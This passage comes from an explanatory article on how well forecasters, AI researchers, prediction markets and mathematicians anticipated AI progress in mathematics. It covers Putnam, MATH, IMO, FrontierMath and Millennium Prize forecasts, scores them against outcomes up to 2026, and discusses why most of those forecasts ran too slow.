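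There is some economic evidence for this view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had not yet had large effects on total output or employment, which is what most forecasters had expected. This evidence is weaker than it seems because companies take time to adopt new technology, but it does count against the idea that existing systems can already replace most workers.

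Progress could also slow down. AI companies have improved their systems partly by spending much more on computing power each year, which they cannot do indefinitely. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training computation and research staff to slow. Their early dates depend on AI research speeding up enough to more than offset this, and that speedup is the hardest part to predict.

Epoch AI found that people who expected a longer wait for powerful AI predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it soon. Both groups can project a trend a year ahead, but they disagree about whether the trend leads to human-level AI, and an accurate one-year forecast does not settle that.

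On the other hand, most recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most over the eighteen months to October 2026, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that people would have forecast well by expecting what the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

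The panel that gave the date of 2050 made the same kind of error. Its members forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026, at 80% success, was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' general forecast may also be too late, though a mistake about software tasks is only modest evidence about law, nursing or management.

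### What can the early failures tell us?

As long as human-level AI does not exist, every forecast whose date has passed must have been wrong, whether human-level AI is one year away or a hundred. Those failures alone therefore don't show that present forecasts will fail too. Forecasts that are too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. If it arrived in 2030, the record in 2026 would look just as it does now, and people who predicted in 2022 that it would come in 2060 would then be wrong too.

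The early failures show that a forecaster's confidence and eminence are poor reasons to believe a predicted date. Simon, Minsky and Good knew as much about AI as anyone, but they had no way to measure how far their programs were from general ability. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any such forecast. Greater uncertainty makes both earlier and later dates more plausible, so it does not justify adding a few decades to current forecasts.

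A better use of the record is to check whether a new forecast repeats an old mistake. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases this way, from the Dartmouth proposal to Kurzweil's predictions. In 1957, forecasters extrapolated from a handful of programs that each did one thing. Forecasters in 2026 have better evidence, including years of measurements from systems that do many things. But they still assume that the measured trends will continue all the way to human-level AI, much as Simon and Newell assumed that a moderate extension of their programs would be enough.

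People will also be able to check the newest forecasts in about a year, rather than having to wait twenty. If a company still prefers to keep its human researchers at the end of 2027, that will be evidence against Lifland and colleagues' forecast, unless AI developers have deliberately slowed down. A partial slowdown could lead to disputes over whether it was "substantial" enough to excuse a wrong forecast.

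## How well have forecasters foreseen AI's progress in mathematics since 2016?

Most forecasters since 2016 have underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics. In 2016, AI researchers thought machines would match the best Putnam competitors in about 2050, but machines did so in December 2025. A week before Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the typical forecast was that one would come in about 2035. Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead have a better but still mixed record.

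### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran its first survey in the spring of 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that 352 machine-learning researchers responded, each estimating when AI would be able to do a few of 32 tasks. Two of the tasks were mathematical. One was to perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam. The other was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, including coming up with the theorems.

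AI Impacts repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), included a third task, solving one of a given list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, without further human help. The table shows the year by which respondents as a group gave each task an even chance of being feasible.

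| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | December 2025, with no time limit |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2060 | 2037 | 2045 | Proofs by October 2026; finding theorems is not yet routine |
| Solve a long-standing open problem unaided | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | October 2026 |

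The forecast in the last row was about 24 years too late, though it was made only three years before the event. The October 2026 date is based on OpenAI's release, in which most solutions to major open problems took a single prompt. The release fits the forecast's wording better than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge guided.

Researchers also got the order wrong. They expected AI to find and prove its own publishable theorems five years before it could solve a famous open problem. In August 2026, Claude did find and prove an important theorem that nobody had given it, but one example doesn't show that AI can do this routinely.

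The 2022 dates come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which uses the median answer, while Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For 2016, the median answers were 2051 and 2066 instead of 2050 and 2060. The difference in method probably explains why the date for theorems seems to be eight years later in 2023 than in 2022. When Grace and colleagues used the same method for both years, the answers on theorems had hardly changed.

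The 2022 forecast for the Putnam was 2027, only a year or so too late. But respondents gave the same year for half of the 32 tasks, including folding laundry, assembling any Lego set, and playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program had already beaten top poker professionals in 2019. Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds suitable, such as five for a fairly hard task and fifty for a very hard one, regardless of the current year. If so, the researchers deserve credit for no longer placing the Putnam among the very hard tasks, but little for the exact date.

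### How wording changed the answers

Researchers gave different dates when AI Impacts asked for the same forecast in two ways, although someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both. AI Impacts asked half of them for the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the others for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

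In 2023, researchers who answered the first version put human-level AI 17 years away, while those who answered the second put it 34 years away. Alexander gives a smaller example from 2016, about sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of doing this said 2020, but those asked how likely it was by 2026 also said 50%.

Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged them. This matters most for questions that few people answered. In 2016, only 45 researchers estimated a date for the Putnam task and only 31 for the theorem task, so perhaps fifteen people saw each version of the theorem question. The year 2060 is therefore a rough average of two small groups' guesses, and many of those people worked in fields like computer vision and had probably never considered the question.

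### The MATH forecasts of 2021

Professional forecasters did no better on their first attempt. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had helped create the MATH benchmark, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to run a contest with $30,000 in prizes. Entrants were asked to predict, among other things, the best score on MATH on 30 June in each of the next four years. The best model at the time scored about 7%.

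The forecasters' median forecasts were 13% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. When he and his colleagues introduced MATH, they had argued that making models bigger would not be a practical way to reach high scores, and that researchers would probably need new algorithms.

Google announced Minerva at the end of June 2022, with a score of 50.3% on MATH. In ten months AI had almost reached the level that the forecasters expected after four years, and by 2025 the best models solved nearly every problem in MATH. Voting among multiple answers accounted for part of the jump, but with only one answer per problem Minerva still scored about 34%, more than twice the forecast for that month.

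The first-year result also depended heavily on the date. The best published score before Minerva was about 7%, so the forecast of 13% would have been too high if Google had published a week later. The timing of a publication can make forecasters look better or worse than their understanding of the field warrants. The later dates are a better test, and for those the forecasters clearly expected slower progress than occurred.

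The contest's forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. On a broad knowledge test covering 57 subjects, they expected a top score of 57% by June 2022, but the best model scored 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress in making image classifiers resistant to deliberate attempts to fool them.

### Odds on Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for an event to which they would assign different odds, and chose an AI being able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work under roughly the same time limits as the contestants. Christiano put the chance at no more than about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

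In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone and then in teams whose members tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median year for an AI gold medal was 2035, and they gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025. The experts' median year was 2030, and they gave it an 8.6% chance by 2025.

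Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so all four forecasts now have Brier scores (lower is better):

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 or better |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | At most 8% | 0.85 or worse |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so everyone did badly. Yudkowsky did best, giving the event at least twice the probability that Christiano did. But all four scores depend on one event, so they are weak evidence of who is the better forecaster.

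In a second forecast about the same contests, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. He agreed on a rule for choosing that problem, usually problem 6. Gemini Deep Think won gold in 2025 without solving problem 6, so under that rule his forecast scores 0.0016, which is almost perfect.

The agreed rule for choosing the hardest problem determined the outcome. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But under the rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. It had also taken up to three days on some problems, far longer than a contestant gets.

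The tournament's participants also underestimated progress on MATH. By June 2024, the best model had reached a score that the experts had given a 21.4% chance and the superforecasters 9.3%. Both groups could take Minerva's result into account, unlike the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest.

Surprisingly, superforecasters did worse than experts in the subject, despite their proven records. They earned those records mainly on questions about politics and world affairs, where expecting little change is usually right, and that habit probably made them less accurate here.

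### FrontierMath and the forecasts for 2025

The most accurate forecast of AI's mathematical ability concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, after MATH had become too easy. It contains hundreds of original problems by professional mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, and the chance of guessing it is below 1%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, which is a good reason to be careful with scores the company reports itself. When FrontierMath was introduced, the best models solved about 2% of the problems.

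That winter, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its readers to forecast what the best score would be at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

The timing of the survey helped. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, note that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, which was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards had to predict a rise from 24%, which was much easier than predicting a rise from 2%.

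The 421 respondents were not typical either. According to Epoch AI, most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. People with such views might have been expected to overestimate progress, but across five benchmarks they showed no consistent tendency to do so:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
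|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters did worse on questions that were not about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, roughly three times the actual figure.

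A longer-range forecast for FrontierMath has not yet come due. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of 339 experts, the same panel that gave a date around 2050 for artificial general intelligence in spring 2026. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. The experts' forecast will probably prove too low, since the best systems now solve open research problems.

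### When would AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

The panel also forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, which is much harder than a benchmark. Members gave probabilities for this happening by 2027, 2030 and 2040. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, discusses the question. The median expert said 60% for 2040 and, as AIgazine reported, 20% for 2030. The median for 2027 cannot have been above 20%, because the 2030 forecast includes anything that happens by 2027.

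OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. People still dispute how to divide the credit, but the threshold of "substantially assist" is low enough to be met either way. The forecast for 2027 was 20% or less, so its Brier score is 0.64 or worse.

The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. For 2040, a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a suggestion from Google DeepMind that AI could solve Navier–Stokes within a year or a year and a half. This was close to correct, although a rival company solved it first. One of the sceptics cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to contribute on these problems, but AI made a serious contribution fifteen months later.

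Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public and scores them, has run several questions about the Millennium Prize Problems. They were not all too pessimistic:

- In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance. They were right to put it above half, though a solution by people alone would also have counted.
- In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, which had a deadline of July 2025, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance, and no AI succeeded in time.
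- In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which isinlor opened in 2020, 230 forecasters gave 38% in November 2025.

The forecasts did not always move in the right direction. In 2024 Metaculus posted a question on when an AI system, operating independently, will solve one of these problems or determine that it is undecidable. The threshold is demanding because a peer-reviewed journal must also publish the proof. In January 2025 Metaculus users gave a median date of December 2033. By June 2026 the median had moved back to December 2035, and the chance they gave to success before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 27%, even though AI had won Olympiad gold and disproved an 80-year-old conjecture between those dates. Only 14 people had forecast by the first date and 17 by the second, and at least some of them had probably not looked at the question for months.

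Users of Manifold, where people bet with play money, reacted more to the news. In July 2025, they put the chance at 31% in the market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* Another market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, uses a list from Wikipedia that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Users put the chance of success before 2027 at 13% in December 2025 and had more than doubled it to 29% by April 2026, though that was still on the wrong side of 50%.

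### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis long after 2026, and their dates varied widely between questions. In November 2025, a group of 21 forecasters predicting a date for each of the six open Millennium Prize Problems put the proof in December 2059. On a separate question about the Riemann hypothesis alone, the median forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and was about 2035 in the week before the proof.

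Mowshowitz adds that it is slightly unfair to treat 2035 as what people believed that week. The site's median includes forecasts that users had not updated, so a fresh set would probably have given an earlier date, though he doubts it would have been anywhere near 2026. The other evidence supports him. In June 2026, according to Coinrithm, a site that collects odds, Manifold users gave a 42% chance that AI would settle the hypothesis before 2035. Tao's suggestion of 2050, which Häggström mentions, came in October, when Tao had good reason to be paying attention.

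Claude did not foresee the result either. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer, posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day period at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

After the announcement, some forecasters may have overcorrected. Within about a week, real-money markets raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. That problem, also one of the Millennium Prize Problems, is whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the new price was an overreaction. Such a large change after one result suggests that little careful thought went into the earlier price.

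### What mathematicians expected

Timothy Gowers made one of the earliest forecasts of the century in his 2000 essay *Rough Structure and Classification*. He asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099, and expected computers to be better than people at proving theorems by then. He thought they would first become useful research assistants. He imagined a mathematician asking a computer whether any large enough set of whole numbers must contain three that are evenly spaced. The computer answers yes because the spacing could be zero, so the mathematician has to rephrase the question.

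The predicted assistant now exists, and the rest of the forecast may come true more than seventy years early. AI has now proved theorems that every mathematician who tried had failed to prove, though it still fails on most of the open problems people give it.

Terence Tao gave a much closer date. In an essay for Microsoft in June 2023, when GPT-4 was only a few months old and often made mistakes in school algebra, he expected the AI of 2026, "when used properly", to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. The forecast came true on time. Alpöge reports that Claude did most of the mathematics in their work together, and Lean removed much of the need for trust. It is more doubtful that AI is trustworthy without a formal proof, since OpenAI had to withdraw or repair some of its October proofs.

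Tao foresaw 2026 very well from three years away, yet he suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis a month before it was proved. The first forecast was about AI as a co-author, and a good co-author can't necessarily solve the most famous problem in the subject. Tao may have been right about what AI could do in general but overestimated the difficulty of one problem.

Epoch AI interviewed Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, about whether AI could ever solve Millennium Prize Problems, and describes him as sometimes sceptical and sometimes enthusiastic. In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts, papers as good as the best few published in 2025. Litt is the judge. He staked three dollars for every dollar he could win, so the bet made sense for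 him only if he thought Besiroglu had less than a 25% chance of being right.

By early 2026 Litt had written that he expected to lose the bet. OpenAI's October papers make that more likely, since most took little computing time and no human guidance. The bet is still undecided, and the outcome may depend on whether Litt considers any of these papers as good as the best work of 2025.

Some people did expect rapid progress. In early 2024 Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher who had worked for years on machine proof, said he had moved his date for a superhuman AI mathematician from 2029 to 2026. His forecast is hard to judge firmly, because "superhuman mathematician" is vague and people still choose most of the questions. But it was far closer than the forecasts researchers had given in the 2023 survey only a few months earlier.

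### Do people remember only the striking misses?

Famous misses are a poor sample of forecasts, as they are for the 1960s, so it is fairer to judge forecasters on every question in a set written in advance. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned such a set, the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament. It had 111 questions, with prize money for accuracy and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 questions that had a clear outcome by June 2023.

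For each question, the forecasters had assigned probabilities across a range of possible values, and Prieto checked where in that range the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, the true value should fall in each tenth of their probability distribution about one time in ten. If it keeps falling near the top, their forecasts were too low.

Over all 69 questions taken together, he found no sign of bias. This supports the objection, since anyone who had heard only about the misses on MATH and the Olympiad would have expected a strong bias towards predicting slow progress. But errors in opposite directions had offset each other, as forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also seemed slightly too optimistic about economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though that could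 be chance.

The tournament did not focus on mathematics. Prieto mentions text and image benchmarks among the biggest surprises. Most of the deadlines came before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. The other 42 questions had no clear outcome yet, and many of them had the latest deadlines, where a speed-up in AI would show most.

Results were similar for the 2016 survey of AI researchers. When Alexander graded its 32 tasks, six had come earlier than expected and six later, with the rest on time or undecided. An early grading of the same survey gave an average Brier score of 0.21, which would have been worse if all the forecast dates had been 50% further away, or closer by the same factor. So the researchers were not generally too pessimistic about AI. But their forecasts for the Putnam and for proving theorems were among the most distant on the list, and now look the worst.

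So the objection holds for AI as a whole but not for mathematics. Forecasters of AI have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, but nearly all who gave dates for major mathematical achievements expected them later than they happened.

### Why were most forecasts too slow?

The short deadline cannot fully explain why the one-year forecast for FrontierMath did so well. Steinhardt's forecasters also had less than a year until their first date, but they were wrong by 37 percentage points. Prieto found that forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

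The people who forecast FrontierMath scores accurately knew which method was working. By January 2025 they had seen reasoning models raise the score from 2% to 24%, and they had good reason to think that companies would push the same method further. In August 2021 nobody had shown that a model trained on technical writing could do well on MATH, so forecasters had only a nearly flat trend to extend. Extending a trend works only while the methods behind it stay much the same, and in mathematics somebody found a better method at least twice in four years, first with Minerva and then with reasoning models.

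Many forecasters also seem to have judged difficulty by what is hard for people. In 2016 the researchers put the Putnam in about 2050, close to writing a bestselling book (2049) and working as a surgeon (2053), and long after driving a truck (2027). That order makes sense for people, since far fewer can do well in the Putnam than can drive a truck. But a computer can check answers in mathematics, which is a great advantage for a machine. Hardly anyone took that into account in 2016, when AI research on mathematics was a small specialty.

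Single events are even harder to forecast, because forecasters have no earlier scores to extrapolate from. They cannot judge how close a model is to proving the Riemann hypothesis from the fact that it has not yet done so. Scientific American could therefore reasonably report, three months before the proof, that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

Many of the slow forecasts failed because forecasters underestimated how much AI's progress in mathematics would speed up in 2025 and 2026. The same error affected almost every forecast that depended on that change. If reasoning models had stopped improving after o3, the Putnam forecast for 2027 and most of those for Millennium Prize Problems would still look sensible today. An early result also does not prove a forecast wrong. A median of 2035 gives an event a 50% chance of happening before then, so its happening in 2026 does not refute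 the forecast.
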